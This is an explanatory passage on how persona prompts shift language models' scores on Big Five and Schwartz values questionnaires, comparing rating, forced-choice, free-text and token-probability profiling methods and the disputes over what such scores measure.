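# How persona prompting shapes the measured values and traits of language models

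## What value and trait questionnaires measure, and what a persona prompt changes

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word from the words so far. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given these models the questionnaires that psychologists use to describe people's personality and values, and scored the answers. They often first add a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as the person or character it describes. This changes the scores, sometimes by a lot, and researchers disagree about what the changes mean.

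One common personality questionnaire includes the statement "I get stressed out easily." A researcher might ask a chatbot how accurately this describes it, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). With no other instruction, the chatbot might answer 2. If the researcher puts "You are an extremely anxious person" before the same question, the answer might rise to 5. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) found a shift of similar size when models wrote responses to short everyday scenes and two other models rated the traits shown in those responses. Average neuroticism was 2.11 without a persona and 4.94 with a persona prompt for that trait. The score without a persona is part of the baseline profile, and the difference between the two scores, here 2.83 points, is the persona shift.

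A persona prompt adds to the text a language model reads and leaves the model itself unchanged. The model computes P(next token | preceding text), the probability of each possible next word or word-piece given everything before it (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model psychometrics*). For a rating question, the relevant tokens are the numerals 1 to 5. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) ranked the probabilities of those numerals in Google's PaLM models and took the most likely one as the answer. With other models, they restricted the output to the permitted numerals. When a persona prompt shifts a questionnaire answer, then, it has at a minimum made a different numeral the most likely next token.

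### The Big Five and the Schwartz values

The Big Five are five broad traits that psychologists use to summarise how people differ. Openness covers curiosity, creativity and interest in new experiences. Conscientiousness covers responsibility and organisation, extraversion covers sociability and energy, and agreeableness covers empathy and cooperation. Neuroticism covers emotional instability and sensitivity to stress. Some researchers reverse neuroticism and report emotional stability, which on a five-point scale is 6 minus the neuroticism score.

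The scheme grew out of the lexical hypothesis, the idea that the personality differences that matter most to a society end up as single words in its language. The hypothesis goes back to Francis Galton in the nineteenth century. Psychologists collected people's ratings on long lists of adjectives and applied factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together. They found five groups. This history matters for language models because their training text is full of the same adjectives, used alongside the same words.

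This research often uses two Big Five questionnaires. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 short statements. The IPIP-NEO has 300, with 60 for each trait, drawn from a public collection called the International Personality Item Pool. It also divides each trait into narrower facets. Extraversion, for example, includes friendliness, assertiveness and cheerfulness.

Traits describe how a person tends to think, feel and act, while values describe what a person considers worth pursuing. Shalom Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* distinguishes ten values by the goal each expresses and places them in a circle. The circle runs from self-direction (independent thought and action) through stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (success by social standards) and power (status and control over people and resources) to security (safety and stability). The remaining four, in order,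 are conformity (restraint that avoids upsetting others), tradition (respect for inherited customs), benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), which is next to self-direction.

Neighbouring values on the circle have similar motives, and values on opposite sides conflict. Pursuing personal success often builds status too, so achievement and power go together. It also tends to get in the way of helping others, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Schwartz summarises the pattern with two dimensions. The first opposes power and achievement to universalism and benevolence, and the second opposes self-direction and stimulation to security, conformity and tradition. Hedonism has something in common with both power and achievement on the first dimension and self-direction and stimulation on the second. Samples from 67 nations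 support this structure.

The circle also implies that if an attitude correlates most strongly with one value and least with another, its correlations with the remaining eight should decline in order around the circle from the first to the second. By the same logic, a persona prompt that raises a model's power score should also raise achievement somewhat and lower universalism and benevolence. If it raises all ten scores together, the model is not reproducing the human trade-offs.

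Researchers usually measure these values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which has 40-item and 21-item versions. Each item describes a person with a goal, and the respondent rates how similar that person is to them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Because a value matters relative to a person's other values, researchers commonly subtract the respondent's average rating from each of the ten scores before interpreting them.

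### How ratings become a score

A questionnaire item is a statement with a rating scale. Agreement with a forward-keyed item counts towards the trait, and agreement with a reverse-keyed item counts against it. On a five-point scale, the scorer replaces each reverse-keyed rating with 6 minus that rating, then averages the ratings for the trait. The ten extraversion items below come from a survey for human participants in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026); the ratings are invented.

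| Item | Keying | Rating | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | forward | 2 | 2 |
| Don't talk a lot | reverse | 2 | 4 |
| Feel comfortable around people | forward | 4 | 4 |
| Keep in the background | reverse | 3 | 3 |
| Start conversations | forward | 4 | 4 |
| Have little to say | reverse | 1 | 5 |
| Talk to a lot of different people at parties | forward | 3 | 3 |
| Don't like to draw attention to myself | reverse | 4 | 2 |
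| Don't mind being the center of attention | forward | 3 | 3 |
| Am quiet around strangers | reverse | 3 | 3 |

The right-hand column adds up to 33, so the extraversion score is 3.3. From here on, "questionnaire score" means a number like this one, computed from the respondent's own ratings.

Reverse-keyed items also cancel a simple response bias when they balance the forward-keyed ones. A respondent who answers 5 to everything on this scale gets five 5s and five 1s, an average of 3. Many scales lack that balance. In the extraversion key that *Exact Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis* (2024) prints, the assertiveness facet has three forward-keyed items and one reverse-keyed item, so the same respondent would score 4. To prepare questionnaires for automatic shortening, *Discovering Semantic Structures in Psychological Scales* (2026) changes "I don't talk a lot" to "I talk a lot". This rewording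 suits an analysis of meaning, but it would leave the scale with no reversed items to offset the bias if someone then administered it.

### "High" and "low" on a continuous trait

Human traits are continuous, with most people scoring near the middle and few at either end. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026) gives human comparison figures for the BFI. Average extraversion is 3.18 on the scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.90. If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people score between 2.3 and 4.1.

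"High" and "low" therefore depend on where a researcher divides a continuous scale. If the researcher divides it at the average, a person with 3.1 is "low" and a person with 3.3 is "high", though their answers barely differ, and the person with 3.3 shares a label with somebody at 5. Separate cutoffs further from the average avoid that problem by giving most people neither label. A score of 5 on extraversion is two standard deviations above the human average, and a score of 1 on agreeableness is almost four below it, where hardly anyone scores.

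### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a test's items, or repeated runs of the test, give the same result. For the consistency of items, researchers most often report Cronbach's alpha:

α = [k / (k − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)]

Here k is the number of items, and each variance is taken across respondents. When items measure something in common, people who score high on one tend to score high on the others, so total scores vary more and alpha rises towards 1. Suppose ten items each have a variance of 1. If they are unrelated, the total has a variance of 10 and alpha is 0. If each pair correlates at one third, the total has a variance of 40 and alpha is (10/9) × (1 − 10/40), or about 0.83.

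The formula for alpha requires many respondents, and a single model is only one. Serapio-García and colleagues simulated 1,250 respondents per model by combining 50 short self-descriptions with five ways of introducing the item and five ways of presenting the scale. So an alpha for a language model describes consistency across prompts that the researchers chose, and different prompts could change it.

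Reliability alone proves little. A model that always picked the more flattering end of the scale would be highly consistent, and its score would track flattery. Construct validity is the further requirement that a score reflect the trait or value it is meant to measure. Serapio-García and colleagues test for it in these ways:

- Convergent validity: the score agrees with other measures of the same trait, as when IPIP-NEO extraversion rises and falls with BFI extraversion.
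- Discriminant validity: the score stays comparatively unrelated to measures of other traits, as when IPIP-NEO extraversion correlates much less with BFI agreeableness.
- Criterion validity: the score relates to outside measures that theory connects with the trait, as when people with higher agreeableness score lower on aggression.

In their study, the outside measures were also questionnaires that the model filled in. A model could therefore pass the criterion test by answering both questionnaires as a coherent character would, which would not show how it behaves elsewhere.

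### Kinds of persona prompt

*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes persona prompting as giving a model a role description that combines demographic variables with psychological traits. In practice, prompts differ in how much information they give about the trait the questionnaire measures.

The most direct prompts use trait adjectives. Serapio-García and colleagues assembled 104 of them, starting from a list of opposed pairs such as "silent" and "talkative". They added qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to ask for up to nine levels of a trait. These prompts come close to supplying the answer. One BFI item is "I see myself as someone who is talkative", and a model just told to be extremely talkative only needs to match the word.

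A biographical description presents a person's life or manner. The 50 self-descriptions that Serapio-García and colleagues used to create variety contain remarks such as "I like to remodel homes" and don't state trait levels. Other researchers write a biography to fit a trait level. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) combines two genders, five world regions and ten personality types to get 100 personas. It expresses the personality type through behaviour. For example, an extravert "thrives in social gatherings and draws energy from conversation."

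A demographic label names a group without describing its psychology. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used eight such labels in contrasting pairs: male and female, aged 20–39 and over 80, left-wing and right-wing, and with and without a university education. Any shift in values has to come from associations between the group and the value that the model learned in training, so these labels are a harder test than a list of adjectives.

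Numerical scores are the most compact form of persona prompt. Sakai and colleagues gave each model a line stating its personality traits, followed by five numbers on the BFI's scale. They set one trait to 1 or 5 and held the other four at the model's own baseline. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* used a similar prompt consisting of answers to twelve personality questions, from which GPT-4 had to infer the character.

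Studies also mix these forms. To make the answers as varied as possible, *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) assigns each persona a gender and a high, medium or low level of each Big Five trait, which allows 486 combinations if the traits vary independently.

### The baseline profile

Without a persona, language models tend to present themselves as agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* describes the most recent direct comparison with people, a November 2026 study by Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff. The researchers gave German-language questionnaires and open-ended questions to 70 people and seven models: OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 2, Microsoft's Orca 2 and Phi-3, and Meta's Llama-3. Each model was tested ten times. The models described themselves as more conscientious,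 agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did, and their profiles changed little from run to run. Human judges also rated the models' open-ended answers higher than the people's on every trait, especially emotional stability. All seven models date from before 2026, so the study provides little evidence about the newest systems.

Sakai and colleagues found the same pattern in English. They gave the BFI to each OpenAI model 20 times and averaged the results.

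| Trait | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 (0.66) |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 (0.73) |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 (0.90) |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 (0.72) |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 (0.88) |

GPT-5 scores about one and a half human standard deviations above the human average on conscientiousness and near the average on extraversion. The models' scores varied far less over 20 runs than scores vary between people, and Sakai and colleagues take this as a sign of a stable personality score. The comparison is loose, because the first spread comes from asking the same model the same questions repeatedly and the second from asking many different people once. Song and colleagues found a similar tilt in values, with baseline questionnaire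 profiles favouring benevolence and universalism over power.

The baseline also limits how far a persona prompt can move a score. GPT-5's conscientiousness score can rise by only 0.31 before it reaches the top of the scale, while its neuroticism score can rise by nearly three points. This may partly explain why *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), which scored dialogues instead of questionnaires, found clear shifts in neuroticism and weaker ones in conscientiousness and agreeableness. It can't be the full explanation if dialogue baselines resemble questionnaire baselines, because openness also starts high and still shifted clearly.

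### Two disputes

Researchers broadly agree that persona prompts move questionnaire scores in the requested direction, but they disagree about what the scores measure. Serapio-García and colleagues conclude that some models, chiefly large ones trained to follow instructions, produce scores that meet the standards of reliability and validity above. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested 244 models and found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in Big Five scores. They conclude that the scores do not measure anything equivalent to human personality in the models. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) accepts that the scores are steerable but cites earlier findings that they also change when a researcher rewords the prompt or reorders the answer options. *The Personality Illusion* reports that personas changed models' self-descriptions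 as intended but had little or inconsistent effect on their behaviour outside the questionnaire.

The second dispute is about whether two extremes are enough. Many experiments use a high-low design, which compares only a very high and a very low persona on each trait. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) is typical. It compares ten personas, one high and one low for each of the Big Five, with a baseline that has no persona. *Do AI Personas Grow?* defines five levels from very low to very high but sets the trait under study only to the two outermost. A high-low design needs only ten personas for the five traits, while testing nine levels of each takes 45. But it doesn't show how a model scores when a prompt asks for moderate extraversion, which is what most people have.

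## Methods for profiling a language model's values

Researchers use four main methods to profile a language model's values. They have the model rate descriptions of people, have it choose between two answers to a dilemma, score the values in text it writes freely, or calculate the probability it assigns to prewritten answers. Each method can produce a profile of the ten Schwartz values, but the methods often produce different profiles for the same model.

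### Ratings on the Portrait Values Questionnaire

One PVQ item for power begins, "It is important to them to be rich." The model answers with one of the scale's six phrases, and a value's raw score is the average rating of its items. The 40-item version has three to six items for each value, while the 21-item version has three for universalism and two for every other value. Song and colleagues gave models each item twice, with the six phrases in opposite orders, and averaged the results. The European Social Survey codes "Very much like me" as 1 instead of 6, so GESIS, a German social science institute that documents survey scales, recommends reversing those ratings before scoring.

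All PVQ items are forward-keyed, so a respondent who leans towards "like me" gets high raw scores on all ten values. Centring removes that lean:

centred score = raw score − the respondent's mean over all ten values

Suppose a model scores 2 on power and 4 on each of the other nine values, and a persona prompt then raises its power score to 5 without changing the other scores.

| | Raw, before | Raw, after | Centred, before | Centred, after | Change in centred score |
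|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 | 5 | −1.8 | +0.9 | +2.7 |
| Each of the other nine | 4 | 4 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Mean of all ten | 3.8 | 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Power rose by 3 raw points, which raised the mean of the ten values by 0.3. The centred power score therefore rose by 2.7, and the other nine each fell by 0.3, although the model rated those items the same as before. Centred scores always add up to zero, so a rise in one value must be offset by a fall in at least one other. A fall of 0.3 in centred benevolence is not evidence that a power persona reproduces the human conflict between power and benevolence. Better evidence would be a fall in the raw benevolence score, or a larger centred fall in benevolence and universalism than in values that don't conflict with power. Centring can also hide a change, since a prompt that raised all ten raw scores by one point would leave the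 centred profile unchanged.

GESIS describes a slightly different official procedure, which subtracts the mean of all the items. This gives universalism extra weight because it has more items than the other values. On the 21-item version, a 3-point rise in power would lower each of the other nine values by 0.29, while the same rise in universalism would lower them by 0.43.

Centring can reverse a comparison between models. In the PVQ-40 scores that Song and colleagues published for Alibaba's Qwen models, Qwen3-30B has a raw universalism score of 5.25 and Qwen2.5-7B has 2.67. But Qwen3-30B averages 5.3 across all ten values, while Qwen2.5-7B averages only 1.7. After centring, universalism is close to Qwen3-30B's average (−0.05) and well above Qwen2.5-7B's (+0.99).

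The second comparison fits the theory better, because trade-offs between values guide action. Schwartz, in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, gives the example of going to church, which may express tradition and conformity but go against hedonism and stimulation. Borg and Bardi caution that a person's average rating can itself be meaningful, and that centring makes the value circle look more regular than it does in raw data. GESIS so recommends centred scores for comparing priorities and raw scores for studying how the values are arranged. A researcher who wants to show that a model reproduces Schwartz's circle should therefore use the raw ratings.

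PVQ scores can support a claim about which values a model rates highest when it describes itself, but they are less useful when the ratings bunch together. Qwen3-30B, for example, scored the maximum of 6 on five values, so those five can't be ranked. The short version of the PVQ also separates neighbouring values poorly, even in people. In German survey data, GESIS estimates a correlation of 0.98 between achievement and power.

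Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave models questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes and beliefs, and compared their answers with those of people in five countries. The results changed significantly depending on whether a model reasoned before answering, and on whether it gave its most probable answer or one sampled at random according to its probabilities. Two common measures of similarity to human answers also correlated only weakly with each other. General attitude surveys also require researchers to infer values from opinions, which Schwartz warns is hazardous because several values may lie behind any one opinion. The PVQ avoids this inference by describing the goals directly, but this also makes its purpose easy to see.

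### Choices between two answers

A model that rates short portraits of people one at a time can rate every portrait "like me". A forced choice prevents this by making the model pick one answer over another, which suits a theory about trade-offs between values. The researcher presents a situation with two possible answers, records which one the model picks, and repeats the question with the answers in the opposite order.

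*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared models' choices with other kinds of response to the same situations. It used 5,144 situations from four collections: 3,000 conflicts about the use of AI, 1,360 everyday dilemmas, 680 short moral choices, and 104 everyday requests and personal dilemmas from Value Portrait. Each Value Portrait situation has five prepared answers, and the rest have two. The study tested 35 configurations, each a particular model with fixed settings. Developers had trained 20 of them to follow instructions. The other 15 were base models, which have learned to continue text and often don't answer in the required format.

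Each configuration responded to the situations through four interfaces:

- **Rating:** the model reads one prepared answer at a time and rates how similar it is to its own thoughts, on a six-point scale.
- **Choice:** the model picks between two prepared answers, in both orders.
- **Free answer:** the model writes a short answer without seeing the prepared ones.
- **Own-answer choice:** the model picks between its earlier free answer and each prepared answer, again in both orders.

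The researchers also gave the models the PVQ-40, but analysed it separately because its portraits don't correspond to the situations.

The researchers first checked whether ratings predict choices. A choice scored 1 if the model picked the answer it had rated higher, 0 if it picked the lower-rated one, and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. They averaged these scores within each collection, subtracted the 0.5 expected by chance, and then averaged the four results so that the largest collection would not dominate. They counted a result as supported only if every collection had at least 80% usable responses, the result was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and its direction was consistent across collections.

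Only 17 of the 35 configurations gave enough usable responses for an estimate, and ten of those met every reporting condition. The median effect among the ten was 0.228, which corresponds to picking the higher-rated answer about 73% of the time, with ties counted as half. All 17 had positive effects in all four collections, so the seven that missed at least one condition also tended to choose the answers they rated higher. At least among models that can follow the format, ratings and choices are related, but too loosely for a rating to predict any single choice well.

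All 18 configurations with sufficient data showed a statistically significant preference for one position, ten for the answer labelled A and eight for the answer labelled B. Every pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased model would pick A half the time. Ministral 8B picked A about 66% of the time and Llama 3 8B about 39%. The typical bias was much smaller, but a study that shows each pair only once can't separate it from a preference for the answer's content. Researchers can control for this bias by showing each pair in both orders and treating a choice as stable only if the model picks the same answer both times.

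Swapping doesn't remove the pressure to choose. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites an earlier warning from survey research that forced choice may replace one response effect with another. It also reports a spot check of six free-text answers by GPT-4, five of which favoured neither side. A forced choice between the same two sides would still have recorded a preference for one side each time. Forced choice can show which of two answers a model favours in the dilemmas tested, but not how strongly, or whether the model would have taken a side if it hadn't been forced to.

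Turning a model's choices into a value profile requires deciding which values each answer expresses. Chetvergov and colleagues used automatic text scorers for this, so any errors those scorers make affect the choice profiles as well as the free-text ones.

### Values scored from free text

Asking for free-text answers comes closest to how people ordinarily use language models. The model answers a question in its own words, and a person or another model then has the harder task of scoring which values the answer expresses.

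People often disagree about which value is most prominent in a text. For *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve annotators read short Russian texts and picked the most prominent of the ten Schwartz values, with two people labelling each of 1,000 texts. The two picked the same value 62.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.58 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Many of the disagreements involved similar values, where more than one reading was plausible. No automatic scorer can match both annotators when they differ, so some uncertainty will remain even with better scorers.

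*AI and My Values* (2026) tried a related task whose results were easier to check. A model inferred people's values from their casual chats, and the researchers compared the results with each person's own Schwartz survey. The two correlated moderately, at about 0.58. When participants compared the two value charts without knowing which was which, 75% thought the survey chart represented them better. The model was at a disadvantage on values that never came up in conversation. The same limit applies to profiling a model from its free text, because an answer about a leaking roof, for example, reveals little about hedonism.

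Chetvergov and colleagues applied five scoring procedures to the same free answers, with very different results:

- One procedure first extracts value-related passages and then uses a model called ValueLlama to judge whether each passage supports or opposes a value. It found no value at all in 47% of the answers.
- FULCRA, a model that predicts a score for all ten values, found several active values in 96% of the answers. Its top two were usually almost tied.
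- Three procedures use a classifier based on the language model DeBERTa, which detects whether a value is present but not whether the text supports it. They apply it to the extracted passages, to single sentences or to the whole answer.

The sentence and whole-answer versions of DeBERTa gave the same top value 82% of the time, but the sentence version matched ValueLlama on only 31% of answers and FULCRA on 32%. Universalism, for example, is one of the two lowest values across models when ValueLlama scores the extracted passages, but one of the three highest when DeBERTa scores the same passages. Part of the gap arises because the classifiers measure different things, since a text can mention a value in order to reject it, but reporting only one profile would hide the gap entirely.

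Three people labelled the values in 200 of the answers to test which scorer came closest to human judgement. Their agreement was moderate (kappa 0.42). The researchers then measured how well each scorer separated the values that most annotators saw from those they didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FULCRA reached 0.89 on the 91 answers for which its scores were available, and DeBERTa on extracted passages reached 0.78 on all 200. ValueLlama matched the annotators least well, at 0.59. The researchers point out that it was built to judge whether a text supports or opposes a value, not to detect whether the value is present. They had chosen it in advance as their main scorer, though, so their main free-text profiles still depend on it.

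*Value Portrait* (2025), the source of the dataset above, checked the value labels in two older text collections, ValueNet and the data behind FULCRA. People rated how similar sample texts were to their own thoughts, and the researchers compared those ratings with the people's measured values. Only 5% of the ValueNet texts and 10% of the FULCRA texts received higher ratings from the people their labels implied. This doesn't contradict FULCRA's good result, because the two findings concern different properties of a text. Annotators can correctly see security in a piece of advice that people who value security don't particularly identify with.

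### Generation probabilities

Song and colleagues calculate the probability a model assigns to each answer in a fixed set. Researchers have already tested on people how these answers relate to values. Song and colleagues avoid scoring free text because errors in the labels could invalidate the profile.

The answers come from Value Portrait. Its 104 queries include messages that people sent to chatbots, Reddit posts and letters to the advice column Dear Abby. Each query has five prepared answers, 520 in all. To link the answers to values and traits, 681 participants each rated how similar some of them were to their own thinking, and filled in short questionnaires on values and the Big Five traits. Each answer received about 46 ratings. An answer was tagged with a value or trait if participants' scores on it had a correlation of at least 0.30 with their similarity ratings. There are 286 value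 tags and 228 trait tags, spread unevenly, with 64 answers tagged for power and only 11 for self-direction.

For each value or trait c, Song and colleagues calculate:

score(c) = (1 / |S_c|) × Σ over s in S_c of [ (1 / |R_c,s|) × Σ over r in R_c,s of log P(r | s) ]

S_c is the set of situations with at least one answer tagged for c, R_c,s is the set of answers to situation s tagged for c, and |·| is the size of a set. P(r | s) is the probability that the model responds to situation s with exactly the answer r. Its logarithm is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, which the model can compute without generating any text.

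Suppose two situations have answers tagged for benevolence. The first has one, with a log-probability of −150. The second has two, at −120 and −140, which average −130. The benevolence score is the average of −150 and −130, or −140. Averaging within each situation first gives every situation equal weight, however many tagged answers it has. A score closer to zero means the model assigns those answers higher probability. The absolute scores can't be compared across models, so the method ranks the ten values within each model.

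Song and colleagues applied the method to eight models, two each from Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS series. They compared the rankings with those from the PVQ using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Model | PVQ-40 with PVQ-21 | Generation probabilities with PVQ-40 | Generation probabilities with PVQ-21 |
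|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.42 | 0.26 | −0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.85 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The two questionnaires agree far better with each other than with the generation probabilities. The same is true of Big Five profiles, where the 44-item and 10-item versions of the BFI correlate at 0.77, but generation probabilities correlate with them at only 0.26 and 0.11. With a few exceptions, the disagreement has no common direction that a researcher could correct for. One exception is that generation probabilities rank hedonism lower and power higher than the PVQ-40 does in all eight models.

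However, 0.74 is a high benchmark, because many PVQ-21 items repeat PVQ-40 items almost word for word. A fairer benchmark would be how well people's questionnaire profiles match their preferences among the Value Portrait answers. Song and colleagues found that people gave slightly higher similarity ratings to answers that fitted their questionnaire profile. The effect was statistically significant, but the partial correlations were only 0.06 for values and 0.03 for traits. Single ratings are noisy, so whole profiles might match better, but most participants had rated only eight situations, too few to build a profile from. The correlation to expect from a person is therefore unknown, which makes it hard to say whether 0.3 for models is low or high.

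The method is also sensitive to answer length. Every extra token makes the log-probability more negative, so a 60-token answer at −2.5 per token scores −150 and a 40-token answer at the same rate scores −100. If the answers tagged for one value happen to be longer, that value ranks lower for every model. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect, and when Song and colleagues did so, the average correlation with the PVQ-40 fell from 0.31 to −0.04. Their main conclusion holds because the two methods disagree with or without this correction, but the profile depends heavily on whether the researcher applies it.

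A more basic issue is that a tag for power marks an answer that people who value power tend to identify with, even if the answer doesn't mention status or control. Chetvergov and colleagues found near-zero correlations between the tags and each of their five text scorers, and they conclude that the two approaches measure different things. A generation-probability profile can therefore support a claim about which kinds of people would feel closest to the answers to which a model assigns high probability, but treating it as a profile of the model's own values requires a further inference.

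The method also requires access to token probabilities, which many companies don't provide for their best models. The prepared answers may be ones a model would hardly ever write. Song and colleagues checked this by ranking the five prepared answers among ten that each model wrote itself. The most probable prepared answer usually ranked near the top for GPT-OSS, but only ninth to eleventh of 15 for four of the eight models.

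### Recognising what an item measures

Song and colleagues next examined why questionnaires give such orderly profiles. On the PVQ-40, the value an item measures accounts for an average of 53% of the variation in a model's item scores, compared with 23% when items are grouped at random. For generation probabilities on Value Portrait answers, the value tags account for about 4%, no more than chance. Human ratings of the same answers show some grouping by value, so the dataset doesn't fully explain the lack of order.

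One explanation is that the models recognise what a questionnaire item is about and answer items on the same topic alike. To test recognition, the researchers showed seven of the models an item with the definition of a value or trait and asked whether the item measured it, yes or no. They scored the replies with F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of true matches the model found. A perfect score is 1. The average was 0.69 for the PVQ-40 and 0.83 for the BFI-44, but 0.09 for Value Portrait. Larger models tended to do better on the questionnaires but not on Value Portrait.

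The contrast comes partly from how items are matched to values. Questionnaire authors write items to express a particular value, while Value Portrait tags come from correlations that a careful human reader might miss too. The high scores on the questionnaires still show that models can tell what most items measure. Testing whether models use that information when answering requires an experiment that changes the wording.

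The researchers therefore rewrote all 84 items of the PVQ-40 and BFI-44 to make their subject less obvious. The BFI item "is talkative", for example, became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". Recognition fell from 0.85 to 0.68 on the BFI and from 0.70 to 0.63 on the PVQ. The share of variation in the models' answers that the intended trait explains fell from 49% to 24% on the BFI, with a drop in all eight models. On the PVQ it fell from 53% to 43%, with a drop in only five of the eight, and this change could be chance (p = 0.078). The average correlation between the questionnaire profiles and the generation probabilities rose from 0.31 to 0.42 for values and from 0.26 to 0.46 for traits.

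These results suggest that obvious wording explains some of the consistency, more clearly for personality than for values. But the rewriting also changed the content of the items. For example, a PVQ item about following rules even when nobody is watching became one about waiting at a red light at an empty junction at 3 a.m. Somebody who values conformity might still drive on, so people could also answer the new items less consistently. Value Portrait's human data contain no answers to the rewritten items, so the effect of less obvious wording is hard to separate from the effect of the changed content.

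Song and colleagues compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions. After tuning, the share of variation explained by the intended value rose from 42% to 61% on the original PVQ items but stayed at about 45% on the rewritten ones. The difference between the two wordings went the same way in all four pairs of models, though four pairs are too few for it to reach conventional statistical significance. Tuning also raised questionnaire scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness in 11 of 12 comparisons, while the corresponding generation-probability scores rose in seven and fell in five. Demographic persona prompts likewise shifted questionnaire scores, but not generation probabilities, in human-like directions.

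### Whether to combine the methods

Chetvergov and colleagues designed STONIC to test whether every method measures the same values, apart from some random error. They found that the methods do not, so they refuse to pool the results. If the methods had measured the same values, averaging their results would have cancelled part of the error and given a better profile than any single method.

Averaging a model's results across methods can produce a profile that matches none of them. One example is GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which was tested on the case of a person in a difficult marriage. When the model rated prepared answers one at a time, it gave the highest rating to one about personal growth and building a support network. When it compared the answers in pairs, a different one won all eight of its comparisons. When it wrote its own answer, it advised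 the person to get a divorce lawyer, make a plan and gather resources to regain control.

Profiles across many models differ as well.

| Method in STONIC | Three highest values | Lowest value | Rank of universalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ-40 | self-direction, universalism, benevolence | power | 2nd |
| Ratings of prepared answers | conformity, benevolence, security | achievement | 6th |
| Choices between prepared answers | self-direction, conformity, security | power | 6th |
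| Free answers | benevolence, security, conformity | power | 9th |

Each row averages a different number of configurations, from 14 for the PVQ to 34 for free answers, so some of the variation between rows may come from the mix of models. Comparing methods within the same model avoids that problem. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, 0.43 between ratings and free answers, and 0.04 between the PVQ and free answers. The PVQ shares no situations with the other methods, so the last comparison changes the subject matter as well as the method. Subject matter itself has a large effect. In free answers, the leading value was benevolence in the Value Portrait situations, conformity in the everyday dilemmas, and security in the other two collections.

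These correlations also depend on ValueLlama, which detected no values in nearly half of the free answers. No configuration had enough scored text in all four collections to meet the researchers' standard for claiming that two methods give the same profile, so they treat the question as unmeasured rather than concluding that the profiles are unrelated. Pooling would hide this lack of scored text, because an answer with no detected values would enter the average as if the model were neutral on all ten values.

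Each of the 17 configurations with sufficient data chose its own free answer over the prepared alternatives more often than the reverse. On a scale from −1 (always the prepared answer) to +1 (always its own), with choices that changed with the order of the answers counted as 0, the median was 0.79. This strong consistency could reflect stable values, but it could equally reflect a preference for familiar phrasing, or for a full answer over a short prepared one. Models often chose their own answer even when its scored values differed from those they had favoured in ratings, which suggests that values are not the whole explanation.

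Other researchers are more willing to attribute a single value system to a model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 survey-type queries to each of 106 models and mapped the answers onto the ten Schwartz values. They represent each model as a distribution of answers, which preserves how much its answers vary, and find that advanced models cluster tightly at the edge of the range of human values. They take this as evidence that models have an internal value system. Their design shows stability across many survey-type queries, but a model could easily have that without the stability across ways of responding that STONIC's evidence concerns.

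Chetvergov and colleagues calculate one combined score for an exploratory ranking of 17 configurations by consistency, in which Qwen3.6 27B comes first. They warn against treating the ranking as a measure of moral quality or alignment. The order barely changes when they replace one text scorer with another, even though the scorers disagree about most individual answers. That stability is mostly an artefact, because half of the formula is the agreement between ratings and choices, which doesn't depend on the scorer.

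## The case that persona-prompted scores are valid measurements

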